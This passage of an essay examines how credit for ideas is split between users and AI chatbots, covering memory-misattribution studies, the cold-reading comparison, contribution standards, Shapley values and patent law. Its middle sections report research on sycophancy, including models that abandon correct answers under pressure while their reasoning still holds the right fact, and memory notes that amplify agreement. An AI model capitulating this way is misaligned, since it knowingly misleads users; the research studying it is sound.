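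Participants made mistakes in both directions, so generosity alone doesn't explain them. Of the participants' own answers that appeared in either kind of list, about 27 per cent were in the wrong one, compared with about 24 per cent of their partners' answers. A follow-up experiment found no reliable difference between the two rates. Hollins and colleagues explain that people recall their own answers more easily, so many of these come to mind when they try to recall their partner's, and some get listed by mistake. People also tend to assume that an answer was the other person's if they can't remember thinking of it. After a week, answers that neither person had given made up 23 per cent of the "partner" lists and 10 per cent of the "own" lists.

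If the same holds for work with an AI, a user who tries to list either their own ideas or the AI's will include some of the other's. This is only a prediction, because the experiments used single words and human partners.

Effort also seems to matter. Typing a rough idea and reading a polished version of it takes little work, so a user who does this should be more likely to overcredit the model. Reworking a model's suggestion for an afternoon leaves many memories of having produced something, which should make undercrediting the model more likely. Zindulka and colleagues found mistakes that fit this pattern a week after people had worked with a chatbot. People tended to claim ideas as their own when they had put them into sentences themselves.

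The third influence is what people believe about the other party, and the films are the best evidence for it. This belief probably matters most when people have little other evidence, either because the two contributions were hard to tell apart at the time or because the memory has faded.

### When the partner is a language model

The partner in *Clever Hands* contributed nothing, so participants were wrong to give it any credit. A language model does contribute something, so giving it 36 per cent of the credit for a piece of work could be too much, too little or about right. Even when the total is correct, people can be wrong about which ideas were theirs. Suppose the lake researcher fairly gave the model half the credit for the two explanations, but misremembered the grazers as the model's idea and the phosphorus as their own.

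Unlike a shared keyboard, a chat also keeps the user's messages and the model's replies separate, and users know which words they typed. The research on unintended movements therefore hardly applies. A user who gives a model too much credit has more likely failed to notice that the reply repeats an earlier message, or has forgotten writing that message. The memory experiments are a better guide to these mistakes than the shared-keyboard experiments.

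Studies in which both partners contributed resemble a conversation with an AI more closely, but their participants made errors in opposite directions. Marsh and Bower's participants claimed words that the computer had found. Marc Andersen of Aarhus University, who studied pairs using a Ouija board, told ScienceNordic that both players helped to create the answers but usually underestimated their own part. He suggests that the brain dampens sensations caused by one's own movements. That might explain why players underestimate their part in moving the pointer, but it can't easily explain why someone would disown an idea they had typed out.

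The habit of judging who did something by who could have done it does carry over to language models. With facilitated communication, learning the facts about the method made people's judgements more accurate. The facts help less with a language model, because the model often could have produced the idea. It might well have suggested the grazers if the researcher had asked only why blooms follow salting. But the researcher had already mentioned the grazers in the question, so the model's ability is not evidence that the idea came from the model.

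## Is a chatbot a cold reader?

In *The LLMentalist Effect*, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) argues that chatbots do what cold readers do, although nobody designed them to. He sees two possible explanations for why so many people are convinced that language models are intelligent. Either the technology industry has accidentally invented a new kind of mind, or the intelligence is an illusion in the user, and he takes the second view. He got the idea from a blog post by Terence Eden, *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer effect?* (2023), which points out that many of ChatGPT's sentences mean little until a reader supplies the meaning.

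### The argument

Bjarnason matches a psychic's show to a conversation with a chatbot in six steps:

1. The audience selects itself. Sceptics seldom go to psychics, and people who think AI is worthless seldom spend their evenings talking to it.
2. Someone sets the scene. The psychic's staff hype the show and warn that the spirits can be unclear. Publicity for AI promises near-human intelligence, and talk of "early days" and "hallucinations" excuses the mistakes in advance.
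3. The psychic picks out part of the audience and makes a statement that probably fits someone there. With a chatbot, the user's prompt does the narrowing down.
4. The person tests the performer. Those who find that the first statements fit keep going, and the rest drop out.
5. A loop of validation begins. Each question brings a statement that sounds specific but is only statistically likely, and the person does the work of making it fit.
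6. The person leaves convinced and tells others.

The fifth step needs statements that feel accurate, and Bjarnason thinks that training on people's rankings of answers supplies them. A ranking can't show which sentence of an answer was false, and low-paid raters rarely have the knowledge or time to check. They therefore judge by tone and structure, so the model learns to sound right. Bjarnason expects it to pick up the psychic's stock devices, including statements like Forer's and the "vanishing negative", in which a psychic asks something like "You don't play the piano?" and can claim to have known the answer either way.

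Bjarnason thinks that AI engineers fooled themselves, much as Hyman did when satisfied clients persuaded him that palmistry worked, and he doesn't accuse anyone of fraud. He also thinks that intelligence is no protection, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they already believe. If he is right, users will be enthusiastic whether or not the model is any good, so the argument is hard to answer with their testimony. Gary Marcus, in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, called the argument "both damning and correct".

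Bjarnason is right that feeling understood by a chatbot shows little about the chatbot, but this doesn't mean its answers are only generic or involve no reasoning.

### What a user's impression is worth

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people fictitious predictions about how they would behave as investors. The participants first filled in sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game, then read predictions supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. They rated the validity of favourable "AI" predictions at about 5.1 out of 7. They rated astrology 0.66 points lower and personality psychology about the same as AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever their supposed source.

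Some of these results fit Bjarnason's first two steps. People found the AI's predictions more valid if they liked AI, believed in the paranormal or were interested in investing. The effects were modest. People one standard deviation above average in liking AI, or in paranormal belief, gave ratings about 0.35 to 0.4 points higher. Analytic thinkers were no more sceptical than others, as Bjarnason would expect. But nobody received a real prediction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rated a good one more highly.

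There is little sign that people accept generic feedback more readily when they think a machine produced it. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, every participant received the same vague personality report and was told that an algorithm had produced it by analysing their answers. They rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9, or 71 per cent of the way up the scale. In 1949, Forer's students gave ratings 85 per cent of the way up theirs. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

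When people can compare an AI with a human, they often trust the human more. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers rated a language model's feedback slightly more useful than experts' feedback, with means of 7.52 and 7.24, but they gave only 5.87 to feedback they *believed* a model had written. They may have disliked a comment first and then assumed an AI wrote it. That can't explain the result of *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, in which 349 people rated the credibility of an online therapy before anyone had started it. They gave it 35.0 when they imagined a human writing the feedback and 30.0 when they imagined an AI. Symptoms after the treatment were comparable whether a human or an AI had written the feedback. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text* describes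 a similar effect among 84 graduate students in clinical psychology.

People's opinion of a text depends partly on who they think wrote it. So a user's sense that a chatbot has understood them is weak evidence that it has, and a user's contempt for an answer "because a machine wrote it" is equally weak evidence that the answer is bad.

According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, the same chatbot responds differently to users with different assumptions about AI, presumably because they write to it differently. So the second step, setting the scene, can change what the chatbot writes as well as how the user interprets it.

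### Are the answers only generic?

Bjarnason calls a chatbot's answers generic because the model produces a statistically likely continuation of the text. But that continuation is likely given everything in the particular conversation, so a very specific conversation makes a very specific answer likely. A cold reader's statement, by contrast, is likely to be true of whoever hears it.

Forer could have shuffled his 39 descriptions before handing them out, and nobody would have noticed. If somebody shuffled a model's replies to 39 users, most of the users would complain, since a reply about salted lakes is no use to a person who asked about a rental contract. But some sentences, such as "You've noticed something that most people miss", would please nearly all 39, and Bjarnason's comparison is a good one for sentences of that kind.

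The blog post *A psychic's con* (2025) answers Bjarnason with an example. The blogger was polishing a Japanese dagger and getting horrible results. ChatGPT explained that this steel needs quite different stones from the steel the blogger had trained with, and a human teacher confirmed this by telephone the next day. The blogger kept following ChatGPT's guidance until the hamon, the visible pattern left by hardening the edge, stood out clearly. This visible result is better evidence than a feeling of being understood, but it is one user's account of one success, and the blogger doesn't say how often such advice failed. The post also includes ChatGPT's description of the blogger, who calls it "brutal. And true," which is personal validation, the procedure that Forer discredited.

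*A psychic's con* also objects that Bjarnason allows only two explanations and omits a third, that engineers deliberately imitated parts of human thinking and partly succeeded. This objection seems right, and it allows for a model that reasons well about some things while its users overestimate how much it understands.

Computer-checked mathematics is the clearest evidence against the claim that no reasoning is behind a chatbot's answers. In 2025 and 2026, AI models produced proofs of open problems, and proof-checking programs verified every step. Subjective validation can't explain this, because it requires a person to fill gaps with personal meaning, and here a program did the checking. Someone could still refuse to call the process "reasoning" because it differs from what people do, but that is a dispute about the word. A verified proof also doesn't show who had the idea for it, since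 a mathematician may have supplied the strategy in the prompt.

### Do ratings reward agreement?

The claim about training needs a separate test, because it could be true of a model that reasons. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 per cent. All four did equally well on neutral questions without this pressure.

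Two hundred people then discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Training on ratings like these would push a model away from the behaviour that kept its answers accurate. But Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler tone, and they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. People also didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, which already sided with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time (50 per cent would be neutral).

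Developers also use AI models as raters, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a weak preference for agreement in human ratings, tested these too. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, and had a model write marking instructions for each. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising a value produced more unwarranted agreement than suppressing it for all 20, but the average difference was only 3 percentage points (39.9 against 36.9 per cent). Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

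Bjarnason's guess about ratings is therefore partly right, though the effect is smaller and less consistent than his essay implies. However, these studies measured agreement, not vagueness. A model that endorses a user's specific but mistaken theory is repeating what the user just said, as Hyman's tea-leaf reader did with a client, rather than making a vague Forer statement. Cold readers get credit both for vague statements and for repeating what clients tell them, and chatbots most clearly share the second method.

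### How long a model holds out

Researchers usually measure sycophancy with false claims. In the first studies, from 2022 and 2023, Ethan Perez, Mrinank Sharma and their colleagues found that models matched their answers to users' stated views and dropped correct answers when challenged. Newer studies use harder material and much longer conversations.

*BrokenMath* (2025) used a language model to alter theorems from that year's mathematics competitions so that they were false but plausible. An expert checked the results, and models were then asked to prove the false versions. Models were more likely to accept a false theorem if they struggled to prove the original, and none of the remedies tested eliminated the problem. Today's models are better at competition problems and probably accept fewer false ones. But people doing research bring them problems that are hard for everybody, so there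 is a greater risk that a model will write a fluent proof of the user's own false conjecture.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who insists on a false belief. The simulated user argued with the model being tested for up to 25 turns, choosing from 24 tactics, such as appealing to emotion or claiming that everybody knows the belief is true. The belief was a factual error in 100 conversations and a stereotype about a group of people in another 100. Tang and colleagues counted a collapse only when the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model collapsed.

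| Model | Factual error, by turn 5 | Factual error, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for factual errors include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the model didn't give the correct answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, although a human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. All four companies have replaced these models or soon will, so the exact ranking matters less than the rise between turn 5 and turn 25, which a short test would have missed.

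Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that conversations in WildChat, a widely used collection of real queries, average 2.5 turns. But a person who has spent weeks on a theory is more likely than most to keep pressing it. If the model endorses the theory after repeated pressing, the endorsement is the user's own idea reflected back, however firmly it is worded.

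A model that gives in may not have been persuaded by the argument. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and Tang and colleagues examined that reasoning at the point where the models gave in. In the tests on factual errors, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83 per cent of the collapses they could examine for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in half of those for Claude. When one simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, DeepSeek gave in on turn 12, although its reasoning had identified agreement as a lie. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position on 44 per cent of the turns that used them, compared with 20 per cent for logical-sounding fallacies and 22 per cent for plain disagreement.

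Users notice only some of this. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who had discussed their opinions with a chatbot sensed that its views and theirs had moved closer together, but by much less than the researchers had measured. Those who had used a version personalised to them found it no more sycophantic than the standard one.

### What memory adds

Jain and colleagues asked 38 students to bring their ordinary questions to one chatbot for two weeks, and the students sent an average of about 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from a student's chats. With the profile, overly agreeable advice rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Two of the models also wrote political explanations,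 which moved towards the student's outlook only when the model could work it out.

Models differed just as much in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. A profile that matched the user raised unwarranted agreement by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini and by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, while another person's profile made little difference. The matching profile had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the question.

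Many memory systems store short notes instead of whole conversations, and this can make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user voices a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They later asked models a question to which that belief suggests a wrong answer, and counted how often a model that had been right without any history switched to the user's answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time when it was given the whole conversation, and 41.2 per cent of the time when it was given only notes made by Mem0, a memory product. The notes averaged 47 tokens, or a sentence or two. On science and medicine the rise was smaller, from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent.

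Bensal and colleagues trace the problem to the notes that memory systems make, which keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, a user's moral mistake came back about as often when the assistant had argued against it as when the assistant had supported it (42.1 and 43.7 per cent). If the user had admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent. Correct beliefs came back just as readily. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memory systems led the model to switch to the right answer on 72 to 87 per cent of the moral questions. The conversations were artificial, but the pattern fits a system that mainly records what the user thinks.

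A memory note from an old chat could turn the lake researcher's question about the grazers into a firmer claim. Even if the model had objected in that chat that dead grazers don't explain the two-year gap, the note might record only that the user believes salt kills the grazers. The new chat would then start from that belief without the objection.

### What a cold reader can't do

A cold reader usually knows little about the client's problem and has to hide that. A model has learned from an enormous amount of text and can tell the researcher something true about lake sediment that the researcher didn't know. Fluent conversation also isn't the same as cold reading. In *Immediate and Accessible Grief Treatment via Cold Reading Chatbots*, Tracey tried to build programs that would comfort bereaved people by posing as a medium. A scripted version got through a simple reading, but a version that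 learned from examples struggled to learn the technique. It had few examples to learn from, and current models would probably do better if told to try.

A cold reader also watches the client's face for cues, such as a flinch at the mention of money, that leave no record. In a text chat, the model works from the user's written words, so it is easier to trace which ideas came from the user.

A cold reader relies on the client to make vague statements specific, whereas a chatbot often fills in the details of a user's vague ideas. This makes the chatbot more useful than a cold reader, but it also makes a reflected idea harder to recognise.

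ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s, could barely elaborate. It turned the user's words into a question. In Tracey's example, a user who typed "I am unhappy" might get the reply "Can you explain what made you unhappy?" If the lake researcher had asked ELIZA whether salt kills the grazers, it would have repeated the idea in nearly the same words, and the researcher could hardly have mistaken it for ELIZA's.

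A modern model can take the same question much further. It first calls the explanation "delayed trophic release". When the researcher asks for more, it names the water fleas most at risk, suggests how much chloride would kill them and designs an experiment with tanks. Finally, the researcher asks for a summary, and the model writes a page on "the trophic release framework" and its predictions. The researcher's original wording is gone, and a search for "graze" might find nothing.

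Most of that page is the model's work. The researcher learned about the water fleas, the chloride level and the tank experiment from the model. But the central claim, that salt kills the grazers and the algae then multiply, was already in the researcher's first message. It would be a mistake to credit the model with that claim just because it appeared alongside those details, under a name the model chose. If those water fleas turned out to tolerate salt but other grazers didn't, the model's version would be wrong, but the answer to the researcher's question would still be yes.

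## What would count as the AI's own contribution?

Deciding how much of the page on "the trophic release framework" belongs to the researcher and how much to the model requires a standard of contribution. People use several standards, often without saying which, and these give different answers even for ideas as simple as the two in the lake example.

To see the disagreement more clearly, suppose the researcher rereads the phosphorus suggestion and notices that it fits some old readings showing that the bottom water ran out of oxygen in the second summer after heavy salting. The researcher also supplies the step the model skipped. In the classic account summarised in *New Insights into Phosphorus Mobilisation from Sulphur-Rich Sediments*, iron at the sediment surface binds phosphorus as long as oxygen reaches it. Without oxygen, bacteria break down the iron compounds and part of the phosphorus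 escapes. The researcher takes sediment samples and finds this happening in the lake.

### Four standards and two ideas

The simplest standard credits whoever stated the idea first. Under it, the researcher gets credit for the idea about grazers and the model for the idea about phosphorus, and anyone with the transcript can check this. But the standard gives a careful conjecture the same credit as the thirty-first item in a list of guesses. It also leaves out unstated ideas, so a researcher who had suspected the sediment for a year without saying so would get no credit.

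Under a causal standard, a party gets credit for an idea if it would not have appeared without them. Suppose the researcher would never have thought of phosphorus without the model. The model was then necessary, but so was the researcher, whose observation about the two-year gap gave the model something to explain, so both get full credit. The standard can also give too little credit. The researcher had already thought of grazers without the model. If the model would also have suggested grazers when asked only why blooms follow salting, the researcher's hint wasn't necessary either. Nobody then gets credit for the idea, even though the researcher typed it.

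Credit can also go to whoever recognised that the idea was worth pursuing, which was the researcher in both cases here. The model called the grazing explanation plausible, but models approve of mistaken ideas too, so its approval shows little judgement. The model offered phosphorus as one more possibility, and the researcher saw that it fitted the readings.

The last standard is who did the work that made the idea usable. The model turned the grazing question into a testable proposal, but the researcher repaired and tested the phosphorus explanation.

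| Standard | Grazing explanation | Phosphorus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it first | Researcher | Model |
| Was needed for it to appear | Possibly neither | Both |
| Recognised its worth | Researcher | Researcher |
| Made it usable | Mostly the model | Researcher |

Saiph Savage, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, suggests another standard in Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*: "The author is the mind that frames the problem." Framing a problem is a real contribution, but this standard credits the researcher whether the AI reflected the researcher's idea or added its own, so it doesn't help distinguish the two. In the article's opening example, an AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie the same distance apart. Erdős framed that problem, so the standard would make him the author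 of the disproof, though nobody would call him that.

No single standard suits every purpose. The researcher's colleague wanted to know where the explanations came from, and the best starting point for that is who stated each one first, corrected for hints and for ideas that someone had but didn't share. A laboratory deciding whether to keep paying for the model should care more about what the model caused, since it wants to know what it would lose by stopping. *When No One Owns the Judgment* adds that even a complete record of who influenced what can't settle whether the AI's part should reduce a professional's credit, or who is responsible if the result does harm.

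### Why causes don't divide into shares

Asking how much each party caused does not rescue the causal standard. In a 1974 article about genes and environment, reprinted as Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact to produce a single event, there are no separate quantities to measure. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

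Contributions to a conversation can sometimes be counted separately, but not always. In the lake example, the researcher and the model each contributed one explanation, so those can be counted. The tested phosphorus explanation can't be divided this way. The model's suggestion explained the researcher's oxygen readings, and the readings made it more than an untested guess, so there is no fact about what percentage of the explanation came from the suggestion.

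Scientists often respond by studying variation instead. They could collect thousands of conversations and estimate how much of the variation in quality comes from differences between users and how much from differences between models. Lewontin's objection is that the answer depends on who is in the sample. If all the users are equally expert, nearly all the variation will seem to come from the models, even though every result depends on the users' expertise. We also couldn't use a figure for the whole sample to divide the credit for this researcher's explanation.

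### Dividing the credit anyway

Sometimes people have to divide credit even though the causes don't divide, for example when they share out a prize. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for this in the 1950s. As Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it, one imagines the parties joining the project in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each party's share is the value it adds on joining, averaged over all the orders:

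φᵢ = average of [v(Pᵢ with i) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the group that joined before party i, and v is the value a group can achieve without the others. One user and one AI can join in only two orders. Suppose the full result is worth 1.0 in each of two cases. In case A, the user alone reaches 0.1 and the AI alone reaches 0.2. In case B, the user alone reaches 0.9 and the AI alone reaches 0.

| Order | Case A: user adds | Case A: AI adds | Case B: user adds | Case B: AI adds |
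|---|---|---|---|---|
| User joins first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| AI joins first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average (the share) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A shorter calculation gives the same shares. Each party keeps what it could reach alone, and the two split the rest equally. In case A they reach 0.1 and 0.2 separately, which leaves 0.7 that exists only because they worked together. Each gets half of that, or 0.35. This 0.7 is the part that Lewontin says has no natural division, and Shapley's rule divides it by a convention of fairness.

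A good argument for this convention is Shapley's proof that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, parties who always add the same amount get the same share, a party who never adds anything gets nothing, and the credit for two results together equals the credit for one plus the credit for the other.

The rule can still give strange answers. The researcher reached the grazing explanation without help, so for that explanation alone v(user) is 1. Suppose that the model, asked only about blooms and salt, would have named the grazers in 60 per cent of attempts, and that we therefore set v(model) to 0.6. The rule then gives the researcher 0.7 of the credit and the model 0.3. The model only repeated the explanation, but it gets a share because it might have produced the explanation on its own.

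Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, examine whether credit should depend on routes to a result that nobody took. They prove that, once each group's contribution to the actual route is fixed, credit can't depend on other routes if the shares must add up to the total and credits for separate results must add together. In the actual conversation, the researcher's message supplied the grazers. If v records only that, the model's value alone is 0 and the researcher gets all the credit. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that people may still use counterfactuals to set the values, so the proof doesn't determine whether 0.7 or 1.0 is right. For deciding who contributed an idea to a particular conversation, 1.0 is the better answer, because the model's ability to think of the grazers played no part in how they entered the conversation.

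Assigning credit by the route actually taken can reward worse work, though. In one of Doron-Arad and Mossel's constructions, a creator can choose between a poor version of a work that rests entirely on their own contribution and a much better one that rests entirely on somebody else's. A fair rule gives the creator a little credit for the first and none for the second. A researcher whose career depended on such shares would do better to publish a weak explanation of their own than to adopt a strong one from a model. Splitting the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route would remove this incentive. This resembles the acknowledgements in a scientific paper, which name people without weighing their parts, but an equal split also credits people whose work nobody used.

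### Where the numbers would come from

The arithmetic is easy once someone has the values, but the value for the user alone usually can't be measured, because it describes what the researcher would have achieved without the model, and the researcher has now read the model's answer and can't forget it. A similar researcher could try the problem unaided, but that would measure what a different person can do.

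Running a model again may not isolate the AI's value, because somebody has to write the prompt, and a description of the problem may already contain part of the solution. The question "Why do blooms follow salting by two years?" already includes the ideas that salt and the delay matter, and the researcher may have spent a decade noticing both. Christoph Riedl of Northeastern told Northeastern Global News that in longer projects, a single prompt isn't enough to recreate a response.

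All-AI teams avoid the first difficulty. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) approximates Shapley shares for such teams by comparing the team's score with and without each agent. This considers only the case where the agent joins last. In case A it would credit the user with 0.8 and the AI with 0.9, a total of 1.7. That may be good enough for training agents, where the aim is to reward useful behaviour, but it can't divide the credit for one result. The credit for the agent that plans the work is a fixed multiple of the average positive credit of the agents it directs. So even where researchers can rerun every party, they have chosen a rule for valuing the one that framed the task.

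Shapley also warned that the method needs a single number for each group, in units that everyone shares, as with money. It isn't obvious what number to give a phosphorus explanation that lacks the step about oxygen. One person might give it 0.8 because the missing step is in textbooks, and another 0.3 because the explanation fails without it. If the full result is worth 1, the user's share is ½ × (1 + v(user) − v(AI)), where v is the value of what each could have done alone. Raising the AI's value from 0.3 to 0.8 therefore lowers the user's share by 0.25. A precise-looking figure such as 55 per cent may reflect little more than someone's guess about those values.

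### Choosing as a contribution

The model in the lake example made one extra suggestion, but many users ask for dozens and keep the best. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that as AI makes options easy to produce, the human contribution may lie more in evaluating, selecting, rejecting, combining and redirecting them.

Information theory gives a rough idea of how much a choice can contribute. Suppose a model lists 32 equally likely explanations. A person who knows which one is right could single it out by answering five yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list. Choosing one of the 32 therefore supplies up to 5 bits of information (log₂ 32 = 5).

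The researcher's choice often supplies less information. If eight of the explanations would have suited the researcher equally well, choosing one of them only narrows the field from 32 to 8, which supplies 2 bits. If the model had already given one explanation a 50% chance of being right, picking that one supplies 1 bit. A researcher who picks at random contributes no knowledge about the lake.

The five bits a user supplies by picking one of 32 explanations may be a small part of the information needed to find the right one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there were about a million conceivable explanations. Cutting those to a list of 32 that included the right one took about 15 bits, which came from the model and the prompt. But a user who picks one of 32 proposals, asks for 32 variations on it and picks again, for six picks in all, can supply up to 30 bits, enough to single out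 one possibility in about a billion. The result could then depend heavily on what the user knew, even if the user never typed an idea.

The information need not come from the user's head either. If the researcher chose phosphorus by testing all 32 explanations against sediment samples, the information came from the samples, and the researcher contributed the testing. The number of bits also doesn't measure importance. Choosing the right explanation from two takes 1 bit, but it can matter more than choosing a title from 32, which takes 5.

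### New to whom?

When a model adds an idea to a conversation, somebody else may have had it first. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who comes up with it. It is historically creative (H-creative) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. If a child works out something that has been in textbooks for years, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative.

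*Computer Models of Creativity* defines a P-creative idea as one that is new to the person who generated it. The researcher was therefore P-creative in thinking of the grazers, even though ecologists had already published on salt and grazing animals. The phosphorus explanation was also new to the researcher, but it came from the model, so it didn't make the researcher P-creative. It is hard to say whether the model generated the explanation or repeated it. *New Insights into Phosphorus Mobilisation from Sulphur-Rich Sediments* had already predicted that saltier water would worsen the over-enrichment that feeds algae in coastal freshwater wetlands, and a model could have learned the connection from that paper or one of many like it.

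The model deserves credit for bringing phosphorus into the conversation, and the scientists who worked out the mechanism deserve credit for the discovery. A user can correctly recognize that the model introduced the idea and still be wrong about who discovered it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* calls a model's uncredited reuse of published ideas "automated plagiarism", because it happens without anyone intending it. Users can't reliably tell a new combination of ideas from a paraphrase of one paper, and software doesn't solve this yet. Gupta and Pruthi tried several automated tools, including a literature search that compares meanings, and judged them inadequate for detecting plagiarism in research proposals written by models.

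A user may also type an idea that is new to the world and get it back from the model under a new name. Overcrediting the model harms the user most in this case.

### The patent office's answer

Patent law has to decide these questions, because a patent must name its inventors. The United States Patent and Trademark Office set out the current American rules in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025). The rules base inventorship on conception, the moment when an inventor has a definite idea of the complete, working invention. The inventor needs a "specific, settled idea" for solving the problem, and a "general goal or research plan" is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that a person with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research.

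Under the guidance, the same test for inventorship applies whether or not anyone used AI. Only people can be inventors, and examiners should reject the claims in any patent application that names an AI as an inventor. The guidance classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and databases, as tools that may "generate ideas" for the human who conceives the invention. Courts had long allowed inventors to take ideas and help from others, and the guidance cites an 1853 Supreme Court decision that consulting experts did not make Samuel Morse any less an inventor.

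Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that the office's earlier guidance, from February 2024, used the Pannu factors, a three-part test named after a court case. Under that test, an inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice, the contribution must not be insignificant compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what is already well known. The office has since withdrawn that guidance, reasoning that the factors are meant to determine who counts as a joint inventor, and an AI can't be one. The factors still apply when several people work together.

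An explanation of algal blooms isn't an invention, so suppose the researcher wants to patent a device that pumps oxygen to the lake bed when a sensor detects a layer of salty water. If the researcher worked out the device in detail and the model wrote the description, the researcher conceived the device. The same is true if the model suggested a sensor and the researcher designed a working device around it.

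The test is hard to apply when a researcher asks a model for "some way to keep phosphorus in the sediment" and receives a complete design. The researcher started with only a general goal and now has a complete picture of the device, but that picture came from the model. If another person had supplied the design, the law would treat that person as its inventor. The guidance doesn't cover designs supplied by a tool, because its wording, "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", assumes there was one. Under a strict reading of the test, this device has no inventor.

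Having picked the design from 32 would not clearly help the researcher either. The guidance on new plant varieties explicitly requires an inventor to have contributed to creating the plant, in addition to appreciating what is special about it and reproducing it. The same rule applies to plants that people develop with AI. The researcher would have a strong claim under the standard of recognition, but a weak one or none under this standard.

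Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the change a significant shift in policy. In most applications, however, nobody will examine the conversation, because the office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. And since the law doesn't allow an AI system to be named as an inventor, whatever it did, a patent that names only the researcher is no evidence that the researcher, rather than the model, thought of the device.

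## Can each side's contribution be measured?

Researchers have built tools that analyse a conversation between a user and an AI, or the text that comes out of it, and quantify each side's contribution. Their results aren't interchangeable because the tools measure different things. One counts matching words, another traces decisions about what the work should be like, and two measure how well a language model could have predicted the text.

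### Matching words

The simplest approach is to look for the AI's phrases in the finished text. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) describes two experiments that did this. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of the participants could use a chatbot, and the website saved their drafts and chats.

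Jo and Raghavan cut each finished text into overlapping runs of words, ten words long for the stories and three for the shorter pitches. They then searched the chatbot's replies for each run. If they found it, they checked the prompt that had produced the earliest reply containing it. A run counts as the AI's only if that prompt did not contain it too. The adoption score A is

A = (runs that count as the AI's) ÷ (all runs in the text).

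Most people scored either high or low, meaning they kept either most of the chatbot's wording or hardly any. For the pitches, the median score was 0.87 among people rewarded for quality and 0.67 among people rewarded for originality. The method needs only the chat and the finished text, and it works well for measuring how much of a chatbot's wording people keep.

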